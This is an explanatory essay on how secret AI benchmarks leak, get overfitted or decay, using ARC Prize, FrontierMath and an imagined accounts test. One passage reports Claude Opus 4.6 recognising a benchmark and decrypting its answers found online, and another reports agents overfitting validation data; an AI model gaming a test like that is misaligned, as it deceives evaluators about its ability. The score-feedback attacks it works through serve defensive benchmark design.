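The Fable models' scores on ARC Prize's list are almost certainly from the semi-private tasks, because the same list gives Claude Opus 5 the scores that ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026) labels as semi-private. The list does not include the Fable models' test dates or retention terms. ARC Prize most likely tested them under the temporary zero-retention option, which met the condition it had set in June. The two missing ARC-AGI-3 scores may be unrelated to the dispute, since Claude Opus 5.5 has no ARC-AGI-3 score either and the 30-day rule does not apply to it.

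### Agents with access to the web

A model that can search the web may look for the test it is taking. Han and colleagues at Scale AI, in *Search-Time Data Contamination* (2025), examined search agents on three public tests. For about 3% of the questions, the agents found copies of the test with the answers on Hugging Face, a site where researchers share datasets. In March 2026, Anthropic described a more elaborate case in which Claude Opus 4.6 inferred that a question might come from a benchmark, identified the benchmark, found its encrypted answers online and decrypted them.

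An agent can find a private set this way only if the set has already leaked. Finding one is useful to the custodian because it reveals the leak, provided that someone reads the agent's record of the pages it visited.

For a private set, the greater danger is that the agent sends items out. An agent stuck on a page of accounts might paste half of it into a search engine, which would keep a copy in its logs. It might also upload the page to an online spreadsheet or ask for help on a forum. ARC Prize keeps web search off in its tests because searches could leak semi-private tasks.

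The accounts institute could do the same, but a test of research or office work may need the web. In that case, the custodian can run the agent's tools on its own computer, allow connections only to a short list of sites, and record everything the agent sends. Using a saved copy of the relevant web pages is safer, because searches of it stay on the custodian's premises. If the institute instead uses a search tool built into the provider's API, it depends on the provider to report what the model searched for, and may never see all of it.

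### Training on near-copies

Hidden items do not help much if a developer can make thousands of similar ones. Each task in the first two versions of ARC-AGI shows a few pairs of grids, and the test taker must work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second. The hidden tasks all follow different rules, but they share a format and style with hundreds of public ones. A developer can generate new tasks in that style and train on them without seeing a hidden task.

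Chollet and colleagues call the result knowledge overfitting and report evidence of it in Gemini 3 Deep Think. ARC Prize gives models the grids as plain arrays of numbers, in a prompt that mentions neither ARC-AGI nor colors. The model's reasoning nevertheless included the phrase "Target is Green (3). Pattern is Magenta (6) Solid", which matches the colors ARC-AGI's public displays use for those numbers. Evidently, Gemini's training data included a lot of ARC-AGI material, and the model recognized the format from the numbers alone.

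The model's knowledge of the color code is good evidence that it was familiar with the format, but not that a private task leaked, since it could have learned the code from public web pages. Chollet and colleagues say they cannot tell whether the familiarity was intentional or how much it raised the model's score. Knowing that 3 means green probably helps very little, but practice on thousands of similar puzzles could help a great deal.

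The foundation's own competition shows how useful near-copies can be. The winning team in 2025, NVARC, relied heavily on synthetic puzzles, which the rules allowed, and scored 24% on the fully private tasks of ARC-AGI-2, compared with 17% for the second-placed team. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the best entry a year later reached 91% on the private set, again with software that can run offline. High scores on ARC-AGI-2 are therefore possible without any leak through a provider's logs, so the 90% or more that many commercial models now get on the semi-private tasks is weak evidence that those tasks have leaked.

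In March 2026 ARC Prize changed the format with ARC-AGI-3, a set of small games whose rules the player has to discover. The best verified score was only 7.78% in early July, but later that month Claude Opus 5 scored 30%. The Decoder compared this jump with results on Witness, a private set of puzzle games by Guanghan Ning. On Witness, Opus 5 tied with Fable 5 and Kimi K3, and its lead over the earlier Opus 4.8 was far smaller than on ARC-AGI-3. It stated the hidden rules of one game with familiar mechanics before making a move, but did worse than Opus 4.8 on another that combined rules in a less usual way.

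Ning thinks this pattern fits training on games of the same genre, although no one can tell from the Witness results what data Anthropic used. Greg Kamradt of ARC Prize replied that the results do not rule out a broader improvement in reasoning, and that a game with familiar mechanics may not test novelty at all. Two games are too few to decide between these explanations. Comparing ARC-AGI-3 with a differently built test of the same skill was still sensible, because only the developer knows what was in the training data.

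The accounts institute faces the same problem. A developer could study the five published samples and hire accountants to write 10,000 more pages, each with one wrong line. Its next model might be excellent at finding the wrong line on a page but no better at reviewing a real company's books, which may contain no errors or many. Keeping the test items secret would not prevent this. The institute could use several formats in the test and leave at least one out of the public samples.

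### Marker strings

Custodians can also try to detect leaks of the items themselves. Test makers put a marker string, a long random code often called a canary, in every file of a test. Developers can search their training data for the code and remove any document that contains it. If a finished model can complete the code, the code must have been in its training data.

A marker code keeps a test out of training data only if developers look for the code and copies of the test keep it. People who copy a question into a blog post or a forum rarely copy the marker too. BIG-bench, a large public collection of tests, has had a marker from the start. OpenAI's technical report on GPT-4 (2023) says that parts of BIG-bench nevertheless got into the training data by mistake, and that the company therefore left the test out of its results.

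A custodian can hide a marker inside a private item, where it looks like ordinary content. The accounts institute might do it in four steps:

1. It generates 1,000 random invoice numbers of the same length and picks one by lot.
2. It prints that number on a page of accounts before sending the page to a provider, and keeps the other 999 secret.
3. When a later model appears, it measures how probable the model finds each of the 1,000 numbers at that place on the page.
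4. It checks where the real number ranks.

If a model never trained on the page, the real number is as likely to come first as any other, so it has a 1 in 1,000 chance of doing so. If it does come first, that is strong evidence of a leak. If the institute gave each provider a different number, it also knows whose copy leaked.

The third step requires a model's probabilities, which the institute can compute for an open-weight model but which many APIs do not return. The institute could instead ask a closed model to fill in the missing number, but a model may learn the answer to an item without memorising a twelve-digit number, so a failure to produce it is only weak evidence that the item has not leaked. The check also sends the page out again, so the institute should use items it is ready to retire. An obvious marker also identifies the prompt as a test to both the provider and the model.

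### Freshly written twins

A custodian that suspects a leak can write a second test as similar as possible to the first and see whether models do worse on it. The best-known example is GSM1k, described in *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic* (2024). Zhang and colleagues at Scale AI had people write about 1,200 new problems to match GSM8K, a popular public set of school mathematics problems. They matched the two sets on features such as the number of solution steps and how often people solved the problems.

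Some models scored up to 8 percentage points lower on the new problems, though the leading models of the time showed little or no drop. Models that assigned a higher probability to the text of the old problems tended to have larger drops, which suggests that memorisation explains part of the difference.

Unlike a marker, a twin test can reveal a leak even if the leaked copies were reworded. But it is expensive, and its accuracy depends on how closely the twins match the original items in difficulty. If the accounts institute wrote 250 twins for its 250 working items, a model scoring about 80% would have to do 7 points worse on the twins before the institute could rule out chance. The accountants could easily produce a gap of that size by writing slightly harder pages the second time. Running a few older open-weight models, released before any provider received the original items, would show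 how much of the gap is due to difficulty.

When testing closed models, a custodian can get only one clean comparison from a twin test. After that, the twins are semi-private, like the other items.

### Gaps between public and hidden scores

Most custodians publish some of their items, so they already have a public set and a secret set to compare. When an outside team submits an open-source system, ARC Prize accepts the new score only if the public and semi-private results are close enough. The permitted difference is 10 percentage points for ARC-AGI-1, 15 for ARC-AGI-3, and 3 for ARC-AGI-2, whose two sets are the most closely matched in difficulty.

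A much higher score on the public tasks than on the semi-private ones suggests that a system has memorised the public tasks. The Decoder cites an analysis by the AI company Poetiq, which found that many language models did much worse on semi-private ARC tasks than on public ones. Chance can also produce a gap. The semi-private set of ARC-AGI-2 has 120 tasks. If the public set has as many, and both are random samples of equally hard tasks, a system that solves half of them without memorising any would have scores more than 3 percentage points apart about 64% of the time. ARC Prize matched the sets deliberately, so the true figure should be lower, but one gap of that size is still weak evidence of cheating.

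The 15-point range for ARC-AGI-3 has the opposite weakness. ARC-AGI-3's public games are harder than the hidden ones, so models should do better on the hidden games. But Zeng, Wang and colleagues report in *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public* that GPT-5.6 Sol scored 13.33% on the public games and 7.78% on the semi-private ones. The rule ignores which score is higher, so this gap of under 6 points would pass easily. With a hidden score of 7.78%, any public score from there up to almost 23% would also pass.

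ARC Prize also tracks the gap between public and semi-private scores over time. ARC Prize says that if the gap narrows, the semi-private tasks may have leaked or developers may have overfitted to them. Either is possible, but the gap also narrows when models approach full marks on both sets.

A simple calculation shows how much. Psychometricians often measure differences in difficulty in log-odds, the logarithm of p / (1 − p), where p is the share of correct answers. Suppose the hidden tasks are harder than the public ones by a constant 0.4 on this scale, and that nothing ever leaks. As models improve, the scores would be:

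| Public score | Hidden score | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 6.9% | 3.1 points |
| 55% | 45% | 10 points |
| 75% | 66.8% | 8.2 points |
| 90% | 85.8% | 4.2 points |
| 98% | 97% | 1 point |

The gap falls from 10 points to 1 without any leak. On ARC-AGI-1, where ten entries on the foundation's results list all score 98.5%, a narrow gap is now almost useless for judging whether items were exposed.

The foundation's reasoning has to be reversed for ARC-AGI-3, because its hidden games are easier than its public ones. A leak of the hidden games would raise the higher of the two scores and widen the gap between them. If both public and hidden items leak, or a developer trains on near-copies of both, the two scores can rise together, leaving the gap unchanged.

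Measuring the gap in log-odds would remove most of the effect of saturation, since the gap stays at 0.4 in every row of the table. But at a score of 90% on two sets of 120 tasks, sampling error gives the difference a standard error of about 0.43, which is larger than the gap. ARC Prize says it can invalidate a developer's results and permanently ban it for targeting the hidden tasks, but a change of this size in one model's scores would be very weak grounds for either penalty.

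A fairer comparison would use two models with the same public score, one from a developer whose servers have already received the hidden items and one from a developer taking the test for the first time. Saturation should affect both about equally. If models from developers that had already received the items repeatedly did better on them, a leak through those developers would be a good explanation. Each developer can take the test for the first time only once, so the custodian should save those first results, item by item, for later comparisons.

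## How much does repeated use wear out a secret test?

Even if nobody ever copies the institute's items, developers still receive scores, and each score gives them a little information about the hidden answers. If a developer changes its model and the score goes up, the changes corrected more answers than they spoiled. A developer that keeps every change that raises the score will slowly fit its model to these particular 250 pages, and some of the gain will not carry over to other pages. Fitting a system to a hidden test through its scores, without seeing the items, is called adaptive overfitting.

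### How random guesses can score 60%

Blum and Hardt (2015), in *The Ladder*, describe an attack that requires no knowledge of the subject. Here is a slightly stronger version, for a test of 1,000 yes/no questions:

1. A contestant submits 100 lists of random answers and gets a score for each.
2. They flip every list that scored below 50%, turning each yes into a no and each no into a yes. A list that scored 48% would now score 52%.
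3. For each question, they choose the answer that most of the 100 lists give.

The final list scores about 60%. On new questions it would score 50%.

Random lists score 50% on average, with a standard deviation of 0.5/√1,000, or 1.6 points. Their average distance from 50% is about 0.8 standard deviations (√(2/π)), so after the flipping they score 51.26% on average. This means an average of 51.26 of the 100 lists are right on each question, with a standard deviation of 5 (half the square root of 100). That average is 1.26 above half, or about a quarter of a standard deviation, so the majority is right about 60% of the time.

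For k lists and n questions, the lead is 0.8 × k/(2√n) and the standard deviation is √k/2. Dividing one by the other gives 0.8 × √(k/n). While k is much smaller than n, this means that

accuracy ≈ 1/2 + (1/π) × √(k/n)

The gain grows with the square root of the number of submissions, so a contestant needs four times as many to double it. The custodian can halve the gain by using four times as many questions. Blum and Hardt prove the same square-root growth for their version, which throws away the low-scoring lists.

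| Random lists submitted | Score of the majority vote on 1,000 questions |
|---|---|
| 25 | 55% |
| 100 | 60% |
| 400 | 69% |
| 1,000 | 79% |

Rounding the scores gives only limited protection. It stops a simpler attack, in which the contestant changes one answer at a time and watches whether the score moves. But the majority vote still works as long as the reported scores are accurate to within about 1/√n, which is 3.2 points here. If the custodian reports whole percentages, about a quarter of the lists come back as exactly 50%, and the contestant can discard those and still reach about 61%. Even with rounding to the nearest five points, about 11 of the 100 lists come back as 45% or 55%, and a vote among those 11 gets about 58%.

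### Attacking questions that the developer never sees

A random guess on the accounts test would nearly always be wrong, because a page might have 40 lines. Mania, Miller and colleagues (2019), in *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse*, mention evidence that tests with many possible answers are harder to overfit. The developer also can't prepare a list of answers to questions it has not seen.

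Neither obstacle stops a developer that has two decent models. Allouah and Duchi (2026), in *How Reusable Are Benchmarks with Richer Feedback?*, attack language-model benchmarks with routers, programs that pass each question to one of two models. A router can choose by an arbitrary rule, such as whether a code computed from the question's text is odd or even. The developer can later combine many such rules by majority vote, which requires remembering the rules and their scores but not the questions.

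Suppose two models each score 80% on the institute's 250 working items. Both are right on 175 items, both are wrong on 25, and only one is right on the other 50. On those 50, choosing a model is like answering a yes/no question, so the earlier calculation applies with n = 50.

| Exact scores returned to the developer | Score of the combined router |
|---|---|
| 5 | 82% |
| 20 | 84% |
| 50 | 86% |
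| 100 | 87% |

The combined router is no better at accounts than the two models it uses, and would score 80% on new pages. Yet 20 scores are enough to raise its result by four points, which could easily be mistaken for a year's progress.

### The Ladder

Blum and Hardt's defence is to report a new score only when it is clearly better than the contestant's previous best. To use it, the institute would keep a separate record for each developer:

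1. It chooses a margin, such as 3 points.
2. It marks each new model privately.
3. If the model beats the developer's best reported score by more than the margin, the institute reports the new score, rounded to a multiple of the margin, and records it as the new best.
4. Otherwise it repeats the old best score, whether the new model was slightly better or much worse.

Under this rule, a developer learns nothing new from most random variations. With a margin of 3 points, the reported score can rise at most 34 times between 0% and 100%, however many models the developer submits.

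Blum and Hardt prove that, with high probability, the reported best score differs from the true best by at most a constant times (log(kn)/n)^(1/3). The number of submissions, k, appears only inside the logarithm, whereas under ordinary reporting the error can grow with √k. In a simulated attack on 4,000 labels, the Ladder's error stayed about as small as expected from picking the best-scoring of k random lists. When Blum and Hardt recomputed the rankings of a real photo-quality contest from 1,785 submissions, only a few places in the top ten changed, and the differences were not statistically significant.

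However, the proof is of little use to a custodian with a small test. For 1,000 items and 100 submissions, even the best choice of margin guarantees only that the reported score is within about 33 points of the true score, with 95% confidence. The Ladder should do far better in practice, but *Reducing overfitting in challenge-based competitions* (2016) reports a weakness that lets contestants overfit severely when the test is small.

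A contestant with several accounts can also get several sets of answers. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) calculates that the number of items needed for a given accuracy grows in proportion to the number of accounts. For an AI test, the extra accounts might be subsidiaries or cloud companies that resell the same model.

Scores for separate categories cause a similar problem. If the institute reported results for invoices, payroll and tax separately, a model could set a record in one category without being better overall, and each record would reveal new information about the test. Allouah and Duchi prove that the test size needed grows only with log k when the number of categories is fixed, but with √k once the number of categories reaches the order of log k.

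They also attacked four real benchmarks with five to ten categories each. In one version of the attack, the developer learned only when a submission set a new record for the overall score. In the other, it received the category scores of every router that no earlier submission had matched or beaten in all categories. In the worst tenth of trials, the gap between reused and held-out items was at least 4.1 points with overall records and 8.4 points with category scores, averaged over the four benchmarks. These attacks used 2,048 submissions on one benchmark and 32,768 on the others, far more than a careful custodian would allow. Allouah and Duchi leave open how often ordinary development causes such errors.

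The Ladder also conflicts with the institute's main purpose, because a record of progress needs a score for every important model, including those that did worse than their predecessors. The method is better suited to giving developers feedback on unfinished models.

### The reusable holdout

Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015), in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, propose a different defence, for a custodian that also has a public set of similar items. Their algorithm, Thresholdout, works like this when applied to model scores:

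1. The custodian calculates the model's score on the public items and on the hidden ones.
2. It compares the gap between them with a threshold, such as 4 points, after adding a little random noise to the threshold.
3. If the gap is below the threshold, the custodian replies with the public score, which the developer already knows.
4. If the gap is above the threshold, the custodian replies with the hidden score plus some noise, and subtracts one from a fixed budget, B.
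5. When the budget reaches zero, the custodian stops answering.

A developer whose public score is accurate learns only that it roughly matches the hidden score. The noise prevents the developer from finding the exact hidden score by submitting many models close to the threshold.

The guarantee covers m questions, a tolerance τ and a failure probability β. With probability at least 1 − β, every answer is within τ of the true value until the developer has used up its budget by overfitting B times, provided that the number of hidden items is at least of the order of

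(ln(m/β) / τ²) × min{ B, √(B × ln(ln(m/β)/τ)) }

Wear on a secret test grows only logarithmically with the number of questions a developer asks of it, so the developer can ask a great many as long as few reveal overfitting.

Dwork and colleagues show the danger with random data. They created 10,000 training examples and 10,000 hidden ones, each with 10,000 meaningless features and a label set by coin flip. A simulated analyst picked 500 features that happened to correlate with the label in both sets and combined them to predict it. The predictions scored over 63% on the hidden set, although no method could do better than 50% on new data. With Thresholdout, the reported accuracy stayed close to the true 50%.

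This simulation used looser settings than the proof requires, and the institute would have to do the same. For 100 questions, a tolerance of 10 points, a 5% chance of failure and a budget of one, the constants in the proof require about 1.4 million hidden items. A set of 300 expert-written pages is far too small, so the institute could use the method, but the proof's guarantee would not apply.

### What happened on ImageNet and Kaggle

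Researchers have reused some tests heavily for years, and the damage has been much smaller than the theory allows. In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) built new test sets for ImageNet and CIFAR-10, two image-recognition benchmarks that people had used for almost a decade, following the original procedures as closely as they could. Accuracy fell by 11 to 14 points on ImageNet and 3 to 15 on CIFAR-10.

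Recht and colleagues found that newer models lost less accuracy than older ones when tested on new ImageNet images. AlexNet, an early model, fell from 56.5% to 44.0%, a loss of 12.5 points, while the best model fell from 82.9% to 72.2%, a loss of 10.7. The rankings hardly changed. If researchers had overfitted to the old images, the newest models should have lost the most, because their designers had the most earlier scores to learn from. The new images were probably slightly harder, since scores almost exactly matched the original ones when the researchers kept only the easiest of the new candidates.

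They would have preferred to test on images that each benchmark's creators had collected along with the rest, set aside at random and kept hidden for years, but they knew of no such set for either benchmark. The accounts institute's 50 reserve items are a set of this kind.

Kaggle, a website that runs machine-learning contests, shows running scores on a public leaderboard but keeps a private leaderboard hidden during the contest (*Kaggle Chronicles*, 2025). *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* (Roelofs and colleagues, 2019) compared the two rankings in more than a hundred contests and found little evidence of substantial overfitting.

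One exception was a contest to detect the Higgs boson in physics data, in which the team that led the public leaderboard finished eighth. *Machine Learning scientific competitions and datasets* (2020) reports that the team said it had adjusted its parameters semi-automatically to raise its public score.

Blum and Hardt suggest that researchers often behave like the Ladder without meaning to, because they respond only to clear improvements. Mania and colleagues point to the similarity of competing models. When models make nearly the same mistakes, a developer has fewer distinct options and so is less likely to pick one that scores well by luck.

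*What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit* (Bertran, Roth and Wu, 2026) tested a related idea with AI agents, which may soon make most submissions. Claude-based agents developed models for eight tasks, sometimes over several hundred rounds. When the agents learned only whether a new model was the best so far, they did at least as well on held-out data as when they received exact scores. Their strategies were also simple. In 38 of 41 cases, a new agent could match the result, within a 5% allowance, from a description of 32 tokens (a token is a word or part of a word).

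The agents did overfit when the researchers gave them the validation data and told them to maximise the score no matter what. In that setup, the validation result was more than 10% better than the held-out result at 38 of 102 checkpoints.

All this is good evidence that honest developers rarely overfit badly to a large test by looking at its scores, but it is weaker evidence for a small test. ImageNet's usual test has 50,000 images, and the validation sets in the agent study had at least 5,000 examples. By the square-root rule, the same number of submissions could cause 14 times as much overfitting on 250 items as on 50,000. Bertran and colleagues calculate that after 50 yes/no answers, at most seven of them yes, the error on 5,000 examples could be up to 4.7 points. The same formula gives up to 21 points for 250 items.

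Developers may also be less honest when more money is at stake. *On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set* (2026) cites a recent case in which one deliberately tuned model reached the top ranks of a set of leaderboards. It adds that no earlier study had isolated the effect of every competitor tuning on the test.

### Ten thousand scores from 100 tasks

The private set of ARC-AGI-1 is a small secret test that many people have used. Its 100 tasks have not changed since 2019. According to Chollet, Knoop and colleagues (2024), in *ARC Prize 2024*, four competitions had returned around 10,000 scores on these tasks to participants. This rough figure may be too low, since teams made 17,789 entries in 2024 alone.

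Each answer is a grid of colored squares, so random guesses are useless, and more than a thousand teams shared the scores. If the tasks had been yes/no questions, a single contestant could have worked out every answer from about a hundred exact scores. Even with grids, a team could choose between versions of its program by their scores, or mix two programs as in the router attack. The best private score rose from 33% to 55.5% in 2024. Nobody can say how much of that rise, if any, came from overfitting, because there was no unused set of tasks known to be equally difficult to compare with.

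Chollet and colleagues considered the risk significant and changed the design for ARC-AGI-2. Entrants now get their running scores from 120 semi-private tasks, and a separate 120 private tasks decide the final result. *Climbing the Kaggle Leaderboard* (2017) also recommends that organizers judge contestants only on items for which no score has ever been reported.

The 2024 report says that using two sets eliminates the risk of overfitting to the private one. That is true for a single contest. If the next year's contest reuses the same private tasks, teams will already know their final scores from the first year. One final score per team reveals far less than thousands of running scores, but the information would add up over ten years.

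### Picking the best of 27

Picking the highest-scoring of many versions raises a developer's score through luck, even if the developer learns nothing about the answers. Meta may have gained in this way on Chatbot Arena, which did not require companies to publish the results of private tests. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) identified 27 private Meta versions from anonymous matches collected on the site in the weeks before Llama 4's release. Meta had another 16 on the site's leaderboard for image tasks.

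The researchers don't know how much Meta gained because they could not see the private scores. Instead, they submitted two identical copies of a small model, Aya-Vision-8B. One scored 1052 and the other 1069, and four other models ranked between them. The scores were uncertain by about 20 points either way, so the 17-point gap was unsurprising, but a company could have published the higher score and hidden the lower. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1059 and 1097, and some of that difference may have been real.

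*The Leaderboard Illusion* also includes a simulation, but reports its results inconsistently, giving a gain of about 100 points from 10 versions in one place and about 50 points from 20 versions in another. The experiment with identical copies is more convincing. Many of the researchers worked at Cohere, which competes with the companies they criticise, and they disclose that they had submitted models to the site themselves.

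The accounts test would have the same problem. Suppose a developer submits 27 versions that each have a true score of 80%, with the correlation of 0.5 between models assumed earlier. The highest-scoring one will be about 3.6 points above the average by luck alone. *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation* (2026) describes a similar ambiguity when someone uses test items to choose the best prompt for a model and then reports that prompt's score on the same items.

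Singh, Nan and colleagues recommend that the site publish every score permanently and limit each company to testing perhaps three private versions at once. A custodian could also rescore the chosen version on items that played no part in the choice. The new score would not be inflated by lucky selection, though it would still have ordinary sampling error.

### A budget for ten years

The institute can treat scores as a limited supply and decide in advance who gets them. One possible budget for its 250 working items is this:

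| Who receives the result | How many over ten years | What they receive |
|---|---|---|
| Developer of a released model | 20 (two a year) | One overall score in whole percentages, which the institute always publishes |
| Developer of an unreleased model | None on secret items | Any number of exact scores on retired items |
| The public | One set for each retired group of items | The exact scores and the items themselves |

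With 20 scores, the router attack would gain about four points. A cleverer attack might gain more, but the developer would have to release 20 products that switched between models by arbitrary rules, and its customers might notice. Testing only released models therefore protects the test better than a limit of 20 scores would alone. It also prevents a developer from choosing the luckiest of many private versions.

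Reporting scores as whole percentages would not stop a determined attacker, but it would lose almost no useful information, because the sampling error is already 2.5 points. Rounding to five points would hide real progress from readers. The institute can keep the exact scores on file and publish them when it retires the items. It should not give developers results for single items or categories while those items are in use.

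The institute should count a company and all its subsidiaries and resellers as one developer. Every competitor also sees the published scores, but they are of little use to a company that does not know which answers the other models gave. A company that had recorded the questions could run its competitors' models on them to get their answers, and each published score would then help the company as much as a score for its own model.

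Retiring 100 items in the fifth year would make whatever developers had learned about those items useless, and would also give them a practice set. Until then, developers of unreleased models would have to write their own practice questions. Exam boards also limit how often they show an item, although they worry more about people remembering it.

The institute's 50-item reserve is probably too small to detect a four-point gain, so the institute can't rely on it to check whether the budget was small enough. It has to limit the number of scores starting in the first year.

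## How do items go bad when nobody has leaked them?

Even if no page leaks and no developer gets more scores than the budget allows, the test can still go bad in four ways. An accountant may have put the wrong line number in the answer key in the first year. A correct answer may become wrong when an accounting rule changes. A software update may make any tasks that require an agent to use bookkeeping software impossible. And the best models may become so good that the test no longer separates them, which researchers call saturation.

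### Errors in 42% of FrontierMath

When Epoch AI introduced FrontierMath in November 2024, second reviews of a random sample had found errors in about 5% of problems. In October 2025, Epoch knew of uncorrected errors in 2% of problems.

On 11 May 2026, Epoch AI announced on its *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* page that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. Epoch believed most of the flags were valid and promised new scores after a thorough human review. It released version 2 on 12 June.

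| | Problems in version 1 | Corrected | Removed | Problems in version 2 | Share with errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tiers 1–3 | 300 | 123 | 5 | 295 | 43% |
| Tier 4 | 50 | 12 | 7 | 43 | 38% |
| Total | 350 | 135 | 12 | 338 | 42% |

The final share was higher than the share flagged in May, so the reviewers did more than discard false alarms. Epoch did not explain in its release notes how the reviewers checked each flag or how many they rejected.

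Bad luck in sampling cannot explain the low 2024 estimate. If 42% of the problems were faulty, even a sample of 20 would have one or no faulty problems only about once in 3,500 tries. Problems written later may have been worse, but the second reviewers probably also missed most of the errors. Reading someone else's solution and finding it convincing is much quicker than solving the problem independently.

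Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) describes the errors as "small but critical". One wrong digit in the key is enough to make the scoring program reject every correct answer. Epoch also reports that scores rose across the board in version 2 while the rankings stayed similar. A simple formula shows why:

measured score = p × (1 − e)

Here p is the share of sound problems that a model solves, and e is the share of problems that are faulty. The formula assumes that faulty problems are no harder than the others and never earn credit. If e is 40%, models that solve 90% and 70% of the sound problems will score 54% and 42%. The faulty problems shrink the gap between the models' scores from 20 points to 12 but do not change their order.

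GPT-5.4 Pro scored about 50% on Tiers 1–3 in version 1, where 57% of the problems were sound. By this formula, it solved about 87% of the sound ones. Claude Fable 5 scored 87% on version 2. A graph of the two published scores would show a 37-point gain in three months, but possibly none of that gain would reflect an improvement in the models.

However, the correction may not explain every large jump. Digital Applied's *FrontierMath v2* (2026) reports that GPT-5.5 rose from about 35% to 72.5% on Tier 4, and attributes most of the rise to the corrected problems. The first score equals 17 of the 48 private problems. Even if all 19 faulty problems were among those 48, GPT-5.5 would have solved 17 of the 29 sound ones, or 59%. The remaining 14-point gap between 59% and 72.5% may be due to luck or different settings, since the second score comes from a secondary leaderboard.

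### When errors look like difficulty

The hidden errors had already misled Epoch AI. Its *Less than 70% of FrontierMath is within reach for today's models* (2025) combined 127 runs of various models and found that together they had solved 165 of the 290 private problems in Tiers 1–3, or 57%. Epoch estimated that more attempts would not raise this above 70%. It allowed for errors in another 10% of the problems, which it considered conservative, and concluded that the remaining 20% were probably out of reach for the models of the time.

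Epoch also picked ten problems that no run had solved and gave GPT-5 another 100 attempts at each, but it solved none of them. In hindsight, the share of problems that had ever been solved, 57%, was the same as the share that were sound. Models may already have solved nearly every sound problem, and GPT-5 may have spent most of its 1,000 extra attempts on problems where the program would have rejected a correct answer.

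A smaller share of faulty problems in the held-out part of Tier 4 could also explain why OpenAI's models did better there than on the problems whose solutions OpenAI has.

Epoch can also use the wrong answer keys to look for signs that a model was trained on the solutions. Such a model might repeat a wrong answer from the key, and most FrontierMath answers are too complicated to match by chance. Epoch could compare how often OpenAI's models and other developers' models gave the old wrong answers. A few matches would prove little, because a model can make the same natural mistake as the problem's author. But if OpenAI's models alone matched far more often, it would be hard to find an innocent explanation.

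### Would outsiders have found the errors sooner?

*Humanity's Last Exam* (2025) introduced a test of 2,500 questions in dozens of academic subjects. Its makers published the questions, so anyone could check them. FutureHouse, which builds AI agents for scientific research, noticed errors while testing its agents on the chemistry and biology questions. According to The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong*, FutureHouse then combined human review with AI analysis and judged about 29% of the answers to these questions incorrect or misleading in light of published research.

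Scale AI, one of the exam's makers, ran its own check and found an error rate of about 18%, or 25% by a stricter standard. The disagreement suggests that some of these questions have no answer that all experts would accept. According to The Decoder, the errors arose because expert reviewers spent only a few minutes on each question and did not have to check its accuracy fully.

All this happened within eight months of the exam's release, whereas Epoch AI took 18 months to discover the scale of FrontierMath's errors. No outside group could have audited FrontierMath in the same way, because Epoch needs OpenAI's written permission to share the commissioned problems.

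Secrecy probably explains only part of the difference. Checking a biology answer against published papers is much easier than checking research mathematics, and AI models may not have been good enough to review FrontierMath much before 2026. Publishing a problem also doesn't guarantee that anyone will check it. One of FrontierMath's first public samples contained a nonsensical formula, and apparently nobody told Epoch until one reader noticed it. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* records an error in another public problem. That problem was in a set dated February 2025, and Epoch fixed it only in January 2026. Several models had been answering the problem correctly as written, but their answer did not match the key.

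The accounts institute can find some of its errors by looking at the models' answers. If three models choose the same line on a page and the answer key lists a different one, an accountant should check the page again. Three models choosing at random among 39 wrong lines would all agree only about once in 1,500 pages. But real models make similar mistakes, so their agreement doesn't prove the key is wrong. The check also requires models that can do the task. It would have been useless when Epoch launched FrontierMath, because the six models Epoch tested then could solve almost none of the problems.

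Reviewing items with an AI model can leak them. The model needs the answer to each item as well as the question, and preferably the full solution. If the model runs on its developer's server, the institute has to send the answer key there, which never happens in an ordinary test. The institute should therefore use an open-weight model on its own computer, even if a closed model would find more errors.

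The reserve set is a particular problem because no model has answered it. Suppose the institute has corrected its 250 working items by the tenth year, but 10% of the reserve items still have wrong keys. A model that scores 80% on the working items would score about 72% on the reserve, and the institute might mistake the gap for a leak. Accountants should check the reserve again just before the institute uses it, without seeing any model's answers.

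### Facts that change

Until 2019, international accounting rules let companies leave many office leases off their balance sheets. A new standard, IFRS 16, then required them to record most leases as both an asset and a debt. An answer key written in 2018 could be based on the old method, so a model that followed the new rule would lose a point.

The institute can keep the answer correct by putting a date in each question, such as "under the rules in force on 31 December 2026", or by including the relevant rule on the page. But by 2036 a dated question about the 2026 rules would partly measure knowledge of accounting history, and a model could be more likely to get it wrong because most of its training text describes newer rules. Including the rule avoids this, but then the question no longer tests knowledge of the rule.

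Items in FrontierMath Erdős, a newer Epoch test, have already aged. Burnham's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* describes 68 problems associated with the mathematician Paul Erdős, all unsolved in August 2026, which AI systems must prove or disprove within a fixed budget. Epoch AI reports that 17 have since been solved, a quarter of the total in about four months.

The answers are all still correct, but a model that solves one of the 17 in 2027 may have read the solution, while a model that solved it in August 2026 had to find one. Epoch lists all known solutions and compares their dates with each model's knowledge cutoff, the point at which its training data ends. As of 29 October, the latest published cutoff among the models Epoch had tested was June 2026, before any of the solutions. For each later model, Epoch can use these dates to exclude the problems whose solutions the model could have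 seen.

Accounting rules change much more slowly than this. Items about tax rates might last a year, while an item about faulty addition could last for decades. Accountants can record which facts an item depends on when they write it, so the institute can find every affected page when a rule changes.

### Software that stops working

OSWorld tests agents that operate a desktop computer, and some of its tasks use live websites. To score these tasks, a program looks for particular elements in a web page's code. When the websites changed, the program could no longer find those elements, so it marked some correctly completed tasks as failures. One audit found that this underestimated performance by 28% on tasks that use the Chrome browser.

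Broken tasks lower later models' scores and contamination raises them, so over ten years the two effects could partly cancel out. The scores would then look stable even though both the tasks and the models' exposure to them had changed.

A custodian can store each task as a complete virtual computer, with the operating system, programs and web pages it needs. The task should not depend on an outside login server or a licence that expires. Before each evaluation, staff can run a short program that carries out the task correctly. If that program fails, the task has broken, and they should fix it before testing a model.

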